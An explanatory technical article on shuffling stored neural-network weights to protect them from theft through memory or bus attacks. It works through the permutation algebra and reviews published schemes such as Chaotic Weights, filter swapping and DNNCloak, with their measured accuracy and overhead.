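# Keeping neural network weights secret by shuffling them, and why this protects neither user inputs nor against injected faults

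## What is protected by shuffling weights, and from whom?

Weight shuffling is a method of protecting a trained neural network against copying. The owner stores the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in a secret order that only an authorised device can undo. Someone who copies the memory gets the correct weights but doesn't know where any of them belong. Hardware researchers were proposing the method by 2020, mostly as a lower-overhead substitute for encrypting the whole network, and new versions still appear.

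### Layers, weights and the memory that holds them

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers W, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f. In its shortest form the calculation is y = Wx followed by f. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write it out for a single output:

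y_j = f(W_j1·x_1 + W_j2·x_2 + … + W_jn·x_n + b)

To compute an output, the layer multiplies each input x_i by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies f to the sum. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero. Row j of the table holds the weights that produce output j, and column i holds the weights that multiply input i. The outputs, called activations, are the inputs of the next layer. Image networks use tables with more than two dimensions, called weight tensors.

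Training finds good values for the weights by running through a large set of examples repeatedly and adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Inference is the later use of the network on new inputs, with the weights fixed. Nearly all the expense of making a network goes into finding those weights. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, put the hardware rental for one full training run at $400,000 or more, at the prices of the time, and describe vendors who license a model to other companies for about a million dollars a year. A thief who has the weights avoids both costs and can also study the copy at leisure to find inputs that make the original fail.

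A neural network usually has too many weights to fit on the chip that uses them. An accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, has a small amount of fast on-chip memory and fetches everything else from off-chip memory, normally DRAM, which ordinary computers use as main memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, write that Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external DRAM by filling their chips with on-chip memory, but both had to add DRAM once language models became too large for it.

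A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the processor has to read all of it to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026). With small and medium batches of requests, weights make up 90% to 99% of the data crossing the memory connection. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each of these accesses already uses about a hundred times as much energy as an access to on-chip memory. Any protection that processes every weight on its way into the chip therefore has to repeat that work each time the weights are read, on the machine's busiest connection. This is the main reason designers look for something lighter than encryption.

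### The attacker outside the chip

The same arrangement also lets an attacker steal the weights. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, begins with an attacker who can access everything outside the accelerator chip but nothing inside it. This attacker has two main ways to get the weights.

In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory before its contents fade. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) did this to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, hosting an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. They chilled the Pi's memory to −30 °C with an air duster, swapped its SD card for one of their own, restarted it and copied what was left in memory. They recovered the network's complete structure, and its weights with an error rate of 0.04%, which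 reduced the copy's accuracy by at most 0.5%. The equipment cost less than ten dollars. However, the attack is sensitive to temperature, and the share of data that survived fell to 99% at −20 °C and to 62% at −10 °C.

Intel's software could encrypt the model file, but this made no difference in this experiment, because the host had to decrypt the file before running the network, which left the plain weights in its memory. A useful protection has to stay in place until the weights are inside hardware that the attacker cannot read. The file format also lists the weights in a fixed order, neuron after neuron and layer after layer. Won and colleagues knew the format, so they knew where each recovered number belonged. Shuffling aims to keep an attacker from knowing this.

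The attacker's other option is to probe a bus, the set of wires that carries data between components. Zhu and colleagues placed a protocol analyser on the connection between a host computer and its graphics processor (GPU) and recorded the traffic while the victim network classified one image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and the team had to reverse-engineer much of NVIDIA's undocumented command format to pick them out. After that, they rebuilt each of three image networks within 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

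Bus probing has become cheaper, which weakens the common argument from manufacturers and operators that it is a laboratory exercise needing expensive instruments. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build a probe for DDR5, the current generation of server memory, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The experiment targeted cryptographic keys in encrypted server memory, not network weights. The probe also monitors only one memory channel at a time, on machines that have sixteen, so copying a large model this way would take much more effort than stealing a key. The result is therefore good evidence of what it costs to access the bus, but weaker evidence of what it would cost to copy a whole model. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced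 no plans for a mitigation because it considers physical attacks outside what its product promises.

This attacker is most plausible where memory is in a separate package from the processor, as in small devices, consumer graphics cards and many accelerators outside the data centre. The most powerful data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM inside the same package as the processor. Lee and colleagues note that bus snooping does not apply there and that some GPU security designs treat such memory as trusted.

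Most shuffling schemes are designed for an attacker who can access the memory but not the inside of the chip. The chip's safety matters as much as the memory's exposure, because the secret used for shuffling is usually kept inside the chip. An attacker who can open the package, or learn about the chip's work from its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation (a side channel), is stronger than the one most of these schemes are designed to resist.

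### Two assets and three kinds of harm

Security has three standard aspects. Confidentiality means that nobody reads data without permission. Integrity means that nobody alters data, or the computation on it, without detection. Availability means that the system responds when authorized users need it. Lee and colleagues apply all three to neural networks. They distinguish two assets, and confidentiality and integrity take a different form for each.

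The weights belong to whoever trained the network, and keeping them secret protects a commercial investment. The input belongs to the user, and keeping it secret protects the user's privacy. *Leaking at the Edge*, which describes an attack on a small Google accelerator, gives biometric features and medical images as typical inputs of such devices. A hospital still needs to keep its X-rays private when the network that reads them is well protected, and encrypting the X-rays does not make the network harder to copy.

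The integrity of both inputs and weights matters. A changed input can cause one wrong answer, while a changed weight stays in memory and can spoil every answer until someone reloads the model, since an inference accelerator does not normally update its weights. Fault injection means deliberately causing such errors, in stored data or in the computation itself. An attacker can flip bits in DRAM with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or from software by accessing neighbouring memory rows so often that their electrical interference disturbs the target.

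Which asset needs protection depends on who the attacker is. Zhu and colleagues consider a paying customer, or a customer's employee, who has the device on site and wants to stop paying the licence fee. The inputs already belong to this customer, so the vendor may only need to hide the weights. But if a stranger steals the device, or if one company runs the hardware on data from another company's patients or customers, the user is a victim too, and a defence designed for the vendor may not protect the user at all.

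### What shuffling does

Suppose one output of a layer uses the weights 2, −1 and 5, and the inputs are 1, 3 and 0. The weighted sum is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, and a function f that replaces negative numbers with zero gives the output 0. Now suppose the owner stores the weights in the order 5, 2, −1. A thief who copies them and runs the network without reordering them computes 5 + 6 + 0 = 11, which is wrong even though he has the correct value of every weight. The error passes into the next layer, whose weights are also shuffled. The authorised device holds the secret permutation, the rule by which the owner reordered the weights, and uses it either to restore the order or to rearrange the inputs to match. The device only has to keep track of positions, not change any weight's value. The owner can move single numbers or, to give the device less to track, whole rows and columns at once.

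Designers have suggested shuffling weights for three kinds of machine. The first is the accelerator with external memory. The second is the in-memory computing chip, whose memory array both stores the weights and multiplies them by the inputs. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (2020) explains that encryption suits such a chip poorly, because the chip would have to read out and decrypt each weight before using it, losing the advantage of computing in memory. Shuffled weights can stay where they are as long as each input reaches the right row, and the shuffle pattern is then what must be protected. The third is a fast GPU that the model's owner does not trust, paired with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *MirageNet* (2026) gives the GPU a network with permuted channels (the parallel feature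 maps that image networks pass from layer to layer) and keeps the permutations inside the trusted environment.

### Two other things called shuffling

The literature also uses "shuffling" for two techniques that leave the stored weights in their ordinary order. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) shuffle the order in which a processor performs its multiplications. They draw a new order before every inference, whereas a stored permutation stays the same from one run to the next. The result is unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but an attacker who records the power consumption can no longer tell which moment belongs to which weight. This defends against side channels but not against someone who copies the memory. Lee and colleagues use "shuffling" in both senses, in different parts of their survey.

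The other technique permutes the input. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, divide each image into small blocks, rearrange the pixel values within each block according to a secret key, and train the network on the rearranged images. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With two-by-two-pixel blocks, the network reached 94.70% accuracy with the right key and 25.84% with a wrong one, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network. Like weight shuffling, this method is meant to make a stolen model useless, but the owner has to train a network specially for the key, whereas the owner can shuffle the weights of an existing network.

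### The claim to be tested

Lee and colleagues discuss shuffling stored weights in one short paragraph, based on three designs from 2021 and 2022, namely Chaotic Weights, DNNCloak and a scheme by Goldstein and colleagues. They conclude that shuffling keeps a network's parameters confidential with little overhead, but doesn't keep the user's input confidential or protect against fault injection. They compare it with authenticated encryption, which hides data and also reveals any change to it, but has more overhead.

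Lee and colleagues state their verdict in the survey without arguing for it, so the following sections test each part. The claim that shuffling keeps weights secret needs the most care, because they caution a page later that defences without cryptography often lack any theoretical guarantee. This secrecy depends on how many orders an attacker would have to try and whether he can find the right one without trying them all. The claims that shuffling protects neither inputs nor against faults also need testing, though they seem almost obvious because rearranging weights neither hides inputs nor checks for errors. Some schemes permute the activations along with the weights, which might hide inputs, and an attacker who wants to flip the most damaging bit must first find it, which shuffling might make harder.

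## How can a network compute correctly with shuffled weights?

An authorised device can get correct answers from shuffled weights because reordering a list is a matrix multiplication, and a second multiplication can undo it. A permutation matrix P is a square matrix with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list x by P reorders its numbers. Multiplying the result by the transpose P^T, which is P with its rows and columns exchanged, restores the original order. This means P^T P = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged.

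### Reordering one layer

Multiplying a weight matrix W by P from the left rearranges its rows, and multiplying it by another permutation matrix Q from the right rearranges its columns. An owner who shuffles both stores

W' = PWQ

in place of W. Since P^T and Q^T cancel P and Q, W equals P^T W' Q^T, and the true output y = Wx is

y = P^T W' (Q^T x)

The device reorders the input with Q^T, multiplies it by the stored weights without unshuffling them, and reorders the result with P^T. If the layer also adds a bias b, the owner can store Pb, and the device adds it before the final reordering.

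The device can use this identity to restore W before computing, or it can leave W' shuffled and reorder the input and output instead. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, restoring W means moving about 16.8 million weights, while reordering the input and output moves only 8,192 numbers. The device must repeat that reordering for every new input, but can restore W once for a whole batch. Designers have published schemes of both kinds.

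Shuffling the rows of a weight matrix has a different effect from shuffling its columns. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 0), and let the input be x = (1, 2, 3). The outputs are 1 + 0 + 6 = 7, 0 + 6 + 3 = 9 and 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, so y = (7, 9, 6). If the owner swaps rows 1 and 3, the same input gives (6, 9, 7), which has the correct values in a different order.

If the owner swaps columns 1 and 2 instead, the rows become (0, 1, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 0), and the unchanged input gives (8, 6, 9). This is wrong because the first input is now multiplied by the second input's weights, and the second input by the first's. The device corrects the error by swapping the first two inputs as well, so that (2, 1, 3) gives (7, 9, 6) again.

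Shuffling the columns therefore makes a thief's results wrong immediately, but shuffling the rows does so only if something later depends on the order of the outputs. In the last layer of an image classifier, only the list of class names does. A thief who runs a network with that layer's rows shuffled gets the right scores under the wrong names, and could usually work out the correct names by testing a few pictures of known objects.

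In all the other layers, the outputs pass through f before reaching the next layer. Because f applies the same rule to each number separately, f(Pz) = P f(z) for any list z. For example, if f replaces negative numbers with zero and z is (−1, 5, 2), applying f and swapping the first and last numbers gives (2, 5, 0) in either order. The device can therefore wait until after f to reorder a layer's outputs, and combine that step with reordering the next layer's inputs.

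### When a stolen copy still works

Suppose the owner shuffles the rows of one layer's weight matrix and shuffles the columns of the next layer's matrix in the same way. Each output of the first layer moves, but the weights that multiply it move with it. The network still computes the same results, so anyone who has the shuffled weights can run it without a key, which can defeat the whole scheme.

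Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this out for a network with any number of layers, and credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and bias of one layer and W₂ the weights of the next, the replacement

W₁' = PW₁, b₁' = Pb₁, W₂' = W₂P^T

leaves the output unchanged for every input. The outputs of the first layer are called hidden units, since a user never sees them, and their numbering is arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the reason in terms of a sum: the second layer adds up one contribution from each hidden unit, and the total does not depend on the order of the terms.

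Suppose that, in the example above, W is followed by a second layer with the single row (1, −1, 2). All three hidden values are positive, so f leaves them unchanged, and the output is 7 − 9 + 12 = 10. Now the owner swaps rows 1 and 3 of W, which changes the hidden values to (6, 9, 7), and reorders the second layer to match, as (2, −1, 1). A thief who copies both layers and runs them as stored gets 12 − 9 + 7 = 10, the correct answer. If the owner had instead stored the second layer as (−1, 1, 2), the thief would have got −6 + 9 + 14 = 17.

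Ainsworth and colleagues count 10^3498 of these harmless orders for a small network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image network. Having so many possible orders doesn't protect the model, since any one of them gives the thief a working copy.

Shuffling protects the weights only if neighbouring layers are mismatched in a way that only the key can repair. Let z be the true hidden values, P the row order of the first layer, and Q the column order of the second. A thief who connects the two stored layers directly computes W₂QPz, while the original network computes W₂z. (If the second layer's rows are shuffled too, its results also come out in a different order.) The two products agree for every z if the orders match, meaning QP = I. Otherwise, the authorised device has to insert the reordering Q^T P^T between the layers, which the thief does not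 know.

A thief who only wants to run the model lacks only that single reordering and does not have to learn P and Q separately. Shuffling both sides of the boundary therefore protects against him no better than shuffling one side at random. Storing the permutations safely is also not enough if the stored weights already match, because the thief then does not need the permutations.

Matched shuffling has a legitimate use in the design described in *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024). A server sends weights to a client as very weak pulses of light. The client can calculate with them but can measure each weight only imprecisely. In a simulated network that read handwritten digits with over 96% accuracy, one transmission leaked less than 0.1 bits per weight. A client could average out the uncertainty over many transmissions, so the paper proposes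 that the server draw a new matched permutation for each one.

Shuffling can leave the function unchanged because the client is supposed to run the network. It changes which weight the client receives at each position, which makes the measurements harder to combine. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, the server can also multiply everything entering a hidden unit by a positive factor and divide the weights leaving it by the same factor. This changes the stored values themselves, which shuffling only moves.

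### Convolutions and normalisation

Image networks mostly use convolution layers. A convolution slides a small window, called a kernel, over an image or over the channels an earlier layer produced. Its weight tensor has one axis for output channels, one for input channels and two for the position inside the window. The first two axes behave like the rows and columns of W, so the owner can shuffle the output channels of one convolution and the input channels of the next, and the same rules for matched and mismatched orders apply. *MirageNet* shuffles both, and its trusted environment restores the order of the results.

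In general, no single rearrangement of the image can make up for shuffling the positions of weights within a convolution kernel. The kernel's top-left weight multiplies the pixel above and to the left of the current position, but that same pixel is in the centre of the window when the window moves there. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents software that works out which axes of a network's tensors can be shuffled together, and the software leaves the kernel positions in place for this reason. An owner who shuffles them must restore their order before the convolution runs.

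Some efficient image networks use depth-wise convolutions, in which each output channel depends on a single input channel. Any permutation of the input channels must therefore also be applied to the output channels. Ainsworth and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, which has many such layers, has surprisingly few of the symmetries described above. Fewer symmetries mean that fewer shuffles leave a stolen network working, but also that there are fewer shuffles the device can keep in place while it computes.

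Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range, and most of them can work with permuted activations. Batch normalisation, in its usual form at inference, stores a mean, a variance, a scale and a shift for every channel, so all four lists must be reordered to match the channels. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and variance afresh from all the units together, and neither depends on the units' order, so only the learned scale and shift must be reordered.

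Ainsworth and colleagues point out one exception, group normalisation, though they did not test it. It groups channels by index and calculates a mean and variance for each group. A permutation that mixes channels from different groups changes these statistics, so the device has to undo it before normalising. Shuffling channels within a group, or swapping whole groups, is harmless as long as the scales and shifts are permuted in the same way.

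### Residual connections and attention

A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. This restricts shuffling more than normalisation does, because the input and output must be in the same order. If the true block computes z + F(z) and the stored block outputs PF(z), then z + PF(z) adds the wrong pairs of numbers. The device can undo P before the addition, or the owner can use one order for everything that enters the sum. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes another solution, which permutes the input on the bypass to match the order of the block's output.

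Because each block feeds the next, much of a network can end up sharing one order. Kozyra and Bronstein's software finds only 12 independent permutations in ResNet-18, an image network with 20 convolutions. If an owner wants each convolution to have its own output order, the device has to reorder some values at the additions.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a residual stream, which is a single chain of residual additions from the first block to the last. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which is a pair of ordinary layers with a non-linear function between them. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) distinguishes reordering values inside one of these parts from reordering the stream. The owner can apply and cancel a new order inside the feed-forward part without affecting the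 residual addition. Changing the order of the stream requires matching changes to the normalisation parameters and to every layer that reads from the stream.

Newer language models often have a gated feed-forward part, in which two parallel layers each produce a list of numbers and the model multiplies the two lists number by number. The lists must be in the same order, as in a residual addition.

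For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the numbers in one token's query by the corresponding numbers in other tokens' keys, adds up the products for each key to get a score, and uses the scores to form a weighted sum of the values. If the queries and keys are shuffled into the same order, the permutation cancels out because the same numbers are still multiplied together and the scores don't change. The device only has to fix the order before computing the scores if the queries and keys are shuffled differently.

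Permuted values stay permuted until the next weighted sum. There, either the weight matrix must have its columns in the same order or the device must undo the permutation.

*A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes KV-Shield, a design in which both effects occur together. KV-Shield shuffles the weights that produce queries, keys and values with one secret permutation. An untrusted GPU then computes correct attention scores and a shuffled weighted sum, and a trusted execution environment restores the original order of the sum's entries. The design is meant to hide the user's conversation rather than the weights, but the algebra is the same.

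Yang and colleagues' derivation treats attention as one calculation over all channels. Actual models divide the channels among several heads, which compute their scores separately, so a permutation that moves channels between heads generally makes the scores wrong. With two heads of four channels each, only 4! × 4! × 2 = 1,152 of the 40,320 possible channel orders keep each head's channels together. The factor of two comes from exchanging the heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that this exchange is harmless if each head's query, key, value and output weights move as a block.

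The same work notes that position encodings can further restrict which permutations are usable. The common rotary encoding rotates each pair of channels in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position and on the pair. A permutation that splits a pair, or gives it another pair's angle, changes the attention scores.

All these rules hold in full-size models. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, reordered the residual streams of seven transformers, including Llama-3.1-8B, and changed every affected weight to match. In five of them, Sweeney also reversed the signs of some channels, which their type of normalisation allows. On five short prompts, or five random images for the vision model, the raw output scores changed by at most 0.00013. Differences of this size are rounding errors, because computers round as they add,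 so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

Anyone who copied one of these seven reordered models would have a model that works as well as the original, which is a problem for an owner who wants secrecy. As a control, Sweeney transformed everything in one model except some of its biases, which are a few short lists of numbers. This mismatch disturbed the output badly, changing the scores by as much as 10.1. The test did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how useful such a damaged copy would still be.

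### Shuffling single numbers

The permutations so far move whole rows, columns or channels. An owner can also shuffle the individual elements of a matrix, which allows far more arrangements. The nine numbers in the example matrix W have 9! = 362,880 arrangements if each position counts separately, whereas shuffling its rows and columns gives at most 3! × 3! = 36.

However, reordering the input and output no longer restores the correct result. Suppose the owner swaps just two elements of W, the 2 in the first row and the 4 in the third. The rows are now (1, 0, 4), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0), and the input (1, 2, 3) gives (13, 9, 4). None of the six possible input orders produces the correct values 7, 9 and 6 in any order. The weight 2 belongs to the first sum, but the layer now adds its product to the third, and rearranging the inputs cannot move a weight from one sum to another.

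As a compromise, an owner could shuffle the weights within each row, in a different order for each row. Each sum then keeps its own weights, but each row needs the input rearranged to match. A layer with 4,096 outputs therefore needs 4,096 rearrangements of the input, and the device handles as many numbers as it would if it restored the matrix.

The non-linear function f does not solve this problem either. Applying f to permuted sums gives the correct outputs in permuted order, but shuffling individual elements corrupts the sums before f is applied. With unrestricted element shuffling, the device must therefore return every weight to its row and match it with its input before adding the products.

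## Which schemes restore the order before computing, and what did their tests show?

A device that puts shuffled weights back in order before computing needs a list of their original positions, which can be larger than the weights themselves. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, if the owner shuffles only the rows, the device needs a list of 4,096 row numbers of 12 bits each. This list takes 6 KiB, which fits easily on a chip. If the owner shuffles all 16.8 million weights individually, each position takes 24 bits and the list takes 48 MiB, compared with 16 MiB for the weights at eight bits each.

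A list of that size has to go into off-chip memory, and the owner has to encrypt it, since anyone who reads it can unshuffle the weights. The device would then decrypt three times as much data as if the owner had encrypted the weights instead. Designers avoid this by moving whole rows, kernels or filters instead of single numbers, shuffling only some layers, keeping each shuffle inside a small block where a position takes only a few bits, or computing the order from a short key whenever the device needs it.

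### Chaotic Weights

*Chaotic Weights* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the oldest of the three designs that Lee and colleagues cite, computes the order from a formula. A convolution layer with C input channels and N output channels has C × N kernels, one for each input-output pair. *Chaotic Weights* treats these as a grid and moves each kernel as a whole, so the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel stay together. In a fully connected layer, it moves single weights instead.

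The new positions come from Arnold's cat map, a rule that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold introduced in the 1960s and that image-encryption schemes use to scramble pixels. In a square of side S, with rows and columns numbered from 0, it sends the kernel at (x, y) to

(x + y, x + 2y) mod S

where "mod S" means taking the remainder after division by S. In a 4×4 square, the kernel in the first row and third column is at (0, 2). The formula gives (2, 4), and since 4 divided by 4 leaves no remainder, the kernel moves to (2, 0), the third row and first column. No two kernels land in the same place, because the rule has an inverse: the kernel now at (x', y') came from (2x' − y', y' − x') mod S.

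The owner applies the map τ times. The device doesn't have to go through the repetitions one by one, because τ steps together equal

(f₂τ₋₁·x + f₂τ·y, f₂τ·x + f₂τ₊₁·y) mod S

where f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number after the second is the sum of the two before it. A large τ therefore takes no longer to undo than a small one.

A kernel's new row depends on both its old row and its old column, so kernels that shared an input channel are scattered over many channels. Reordering the layer's inputs and outputs cannot compensate for this, so the device has to move the kernels back. The secret key is very small because it contains only a list of the shuffled layers and the values of S and τ for each. For a layer with 512 × 512 kernels, these two numbers replace a full list of positions that would take 576 KiB.

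To form a key, the owner picks some layers and a τ for each at random, then tries different values of S, measuring the shuffled network's accuracy each time on images not used in training. The owner rejects any S that lowers accuracy by less than a chosen amount, 20 percentage points in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and keeps the remaining one that takes the least time to unshuffle. Lin and colleagues usually needed no more than five trials. One trial with all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor.

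Their results on ImageNet depend on which layer the owner shuffles. VGG-16, an older image network, has 13 convolution layers. In nine of them, shuffling that layer alone reduced accuracy to 1% or less, where random guessing gets 0.1%. Three other layers have twice as many output channels as input channels, so the largest possible square covers only half of the kernels. Shuffling one of these reduced accuracy less, but still by at least 20 points. The first layer has only three input channels, one for each colour, so the map could move just nine of its 192 kernels. Shuffling it lowered accuracy by 1.23 points to 69.29%, which is too little to be useful.

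The size of the shuffled square matters just as much. In a late layer of ResNet-18, shuffling all 512 × 512 kernels reduced accuracy from 69.76% to 0.196%. Shuffling a quarter of them reduced it only to 61.494%, which is probably good enough for a thief. The number of repetitions, τ, made little difference, and all five values that Lin and colleagues tried greatly reduced accuracy.

A minimum accuracy loss of 20 points is a low standard for protection. A stolen ResNet-18 that just meets it still picks the right class out of 1,000 for almost half of all pictures, and choosing the fastest acceptable square tends to favour smaller, weaker shuffles. Shuffling more layers strengthens the protection with little loss of speed. For one key tested on GoogLeNet, another image network, a thief's accuracy was 38.27% with one layer shuffled, 4.76% with two and 0.58% with three. Shuffling three layers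 instead of one reduced the speed by only 1.69 images per second.

The slowdown varied with the key. VGG-16 processed 211.86 images per second without protection, 208.33 with one key and 104.17 with another. Deep layers need larger squares to do the same damage, and larger squares take longer to unshuffle. Lin and colleagues say one layer takes 40 microseconds, but in their own measurements on a server processor, the square they chose for the late ResNet-18 layer took 4.88 milliseconds. They propose that an accelerator unshuffle one layer at a time and never write the restored weights back to memory. But they tested the method on a standard graphics card and processor, so we can't tell from their timings how much it would slow such an accelerator.

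The tests also covered two other tasks. The first was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, here of street scenes, and is scored on how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones. Shuffling a small square in an early layer lowered one network's score by 33.53 points to 40.96%, and in a sample picture the network missed only the most distant car. Shuffling a larger square in a later layer lowered the score to 4.48%, and the network found no cars. The second task was generating names letter by letter, using a small network with three fully connected layers. After a 128 × 128 shuffle in its first layer, this network produced meaningless strings. Smaller squares, and shuffles in the two smaller layers, had a weaker effect, but the names were still wrong.

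Lin and colleagues did not test whether a thief could repair a shuffled network by training it further. They argue that a thief has no training data, and that anyone who had it could train their own network instead of stealing one. Their argument does not cover a thief who has too little data to train a good network from scratch but might have enough to repair a stolen one. Researchers tested two later designs against such a thief.

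### Swapping filters with a short key

Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, use a list of optional swaps instead of a formula. The owner lists pairs of filters for each layer, and each bit of a secret key determines whether to swap one pair. For example, if the first pair is filters 3 and 17, the second is filters 8 and 40, and the key begins with 1 and 0, the owner swaps only the first pair. All layers share one key but have different lists, which can be public. A random 32-bit key swaps about 16 pairs per layer. The owner can give every customer a differently swapped copy of the same network without retraining it.

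The swapped pairs can be whole filters (all the weights that produce one output channel), single rows or columns inside a filter, or a mixture of these. Swapping filters is a form of row shuffling, so a device could in principle leave the filters swapped and reorder the outputs. Goldstein and colleagues restore the weights instead, because some of the hardware for this already exists. Accelerators from Google, Arm and Samsung contain a unit that unpacks or reorders weights as they arrive from memory. In the proposed design, this unit would keep the key in a register, fetch each layer's list of pairs along with its weights, and undo the swaps before passing the weights to the multipliers.

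The manufacturers do not publish the details of these units, so Goldstein and colleagues describe only the principle. They carried out the swaps in software and measured only accuracy, so their experiments do not show how much time, chip area or energy the extra step would need.

Goldstein and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet. With a 32-bit key, swapping filters lowered accuracy by 21.68% in AlexNet, 16.96% in ResNet-18 and 61.64% in ResNet-50. Swapping rows and columns lowered it by at most 2% with keys of up to 64 bits, and by up to 10% with 128 bits. They attribute the difference to the number of weights moved together, because swapping larger groups is more likely to exchange important weights for unimportant ones.

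They present the weaker swaps as an option for owners who want to hide the protection. A network with a few swaps still predicts each class about as often as the original does, so a thief may not notice the change. But a copy that is only 2% less accurate still gives him most of what he wanted. Only the filter swaps made the stolen model substantially less useful, and with a 32-bit key even those left AlexNet and ResNet-18 partly usable.

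The complete system that Goldstein and colleagues outline also encrypts the weights in memory, so the swaps are an additional barrier for a thief who gets past the encryption.

### DNNCloak

The third design, from Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* (2022), uses a small encrypted header attached to each kernel as its secret. Che and Wang call the format a random permutation matrix. Lee and colleagues list it among the schemes that swap rows and columns, but Che and Wang describe shuffling the individual weights within each kernel, so the accelerator has to restore each kernel before using it.

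For a 3×3 kernel, the format works as follows:

1. The owner puts the nine weights in a random order.
2. The owner drops those that are close to zero, a step known as pruning.
3. Nine position bits record which places held a weight worth keeping. In Che and Wang's example they are 110110101, so six weights remain.
4. Order bits record where each remaining weight belongs. One of nine places takes four bits, so six weights need 24.
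5. The owner encrypts the position and order bits and stores the remaining weights after them, unencrypted.

If no weights are dropped, the header for a 3×3 kernel has 9 + 36 = 45 bits. Che and Wang put this at 7.8% of the kernel's size, rising to 12.5% for an 11×11 kernel because larger kernels need more bits per position. Both figures assume that every weight takes eight bytes, which is far more than inference hardware normally uses. With one-byte weights, the header would be 62.5% of the size of a 3×3 kernel and as large as an 11×11 kernel, so most of the advantage over encrypting everything would disappear.

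The format also depends on kernels having several weights. Many networks contain 1×1 convolutions, which leave nothing to rearrange within a kernel, and the large matrices of a language model have no kernels. An owner would have to cut such layers into artificial blocks.

Che and Wang did test a thief who has some data. They gave him 5,000 images, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which he expanded to 45,000 by making altered copies and used to retrain a stolen VGG-16. The shuffled network helped him no more than a fully encrypted one, from which he learns only the structure. For comparison, they also tested a network in which the owner had encrypted only the weight matrices with the largest sums. With 20% of the weights encrypted, retraining brought the network to over 85% accuracy. With more than half encrypted, he did no better than with full encryption.

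This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, since it measures what a thief can do with a damaged copy. But it covers only one network and one small set of pictures. The thief also starts from the stored weights without first trying to work out their original order. An attack that did so would be more dangerous.

To estimate the slowdown, Che and Wang recorded the memory accesses of four image networks and replayed them in a simulator of DDR4 memory. The results are averages and count only memory access time, relative to an unprotected, unpruned network.

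| Protection | Memory cycles |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Full encryption | 1.59 |
| Encryption of 40% of the weights | 1.22 |
| DNNCloak, no weights dropped | 1.26 |
| DNNCloak, 40% of the weights dropped | 0.86 |

In the last row, DNNCloak is faster than the unprotected network only because it prunes weights. Dropping 40% of the weights takes it from 1.26 to 0.86, which accounts for more than half of its advantage over full encryption and all of its advantage over the unprotected network. For VGG-16 alone, pruning reduced the memory cycles by 32%. Without pruning, DNNCloak was slightly slower than encrypting 40% of the weights, but it also hides part of the pattern of memory accesses, which encryption does not.

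Pruning helps so much because it lets the accelerator fetch a 3×3 kernel in one memory block instead of two. The simulated memory sends blocks of 64 bytes, and a 3×3 kernel with eight-byte weights takes 72. With three weights dropped, the kernel and its header fit into 64. VGG-16 and VGG-19, which use 3×3 kernels, therefore took 0.73 and 0.69 times as many cycles as they did unprotected. AlexNet and LeNet, which mostly use 5×5 kernels, took slightly more cycles than they did unprotected. VGG-16 lost less than 0.1% of its accuracy when Che and Wang pruned 40% of its weights, but 4% when they pruned 60%.

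Che and Wang's comparison overstates what shuffling saves because they did not give the other methods the same pruning, although an owner could prune an encrypted or unprotected network too. They tie pruning to the permutation because ordinary pruned formats can reveal which weights are zero, while their format keeps that information in the encrypted header.

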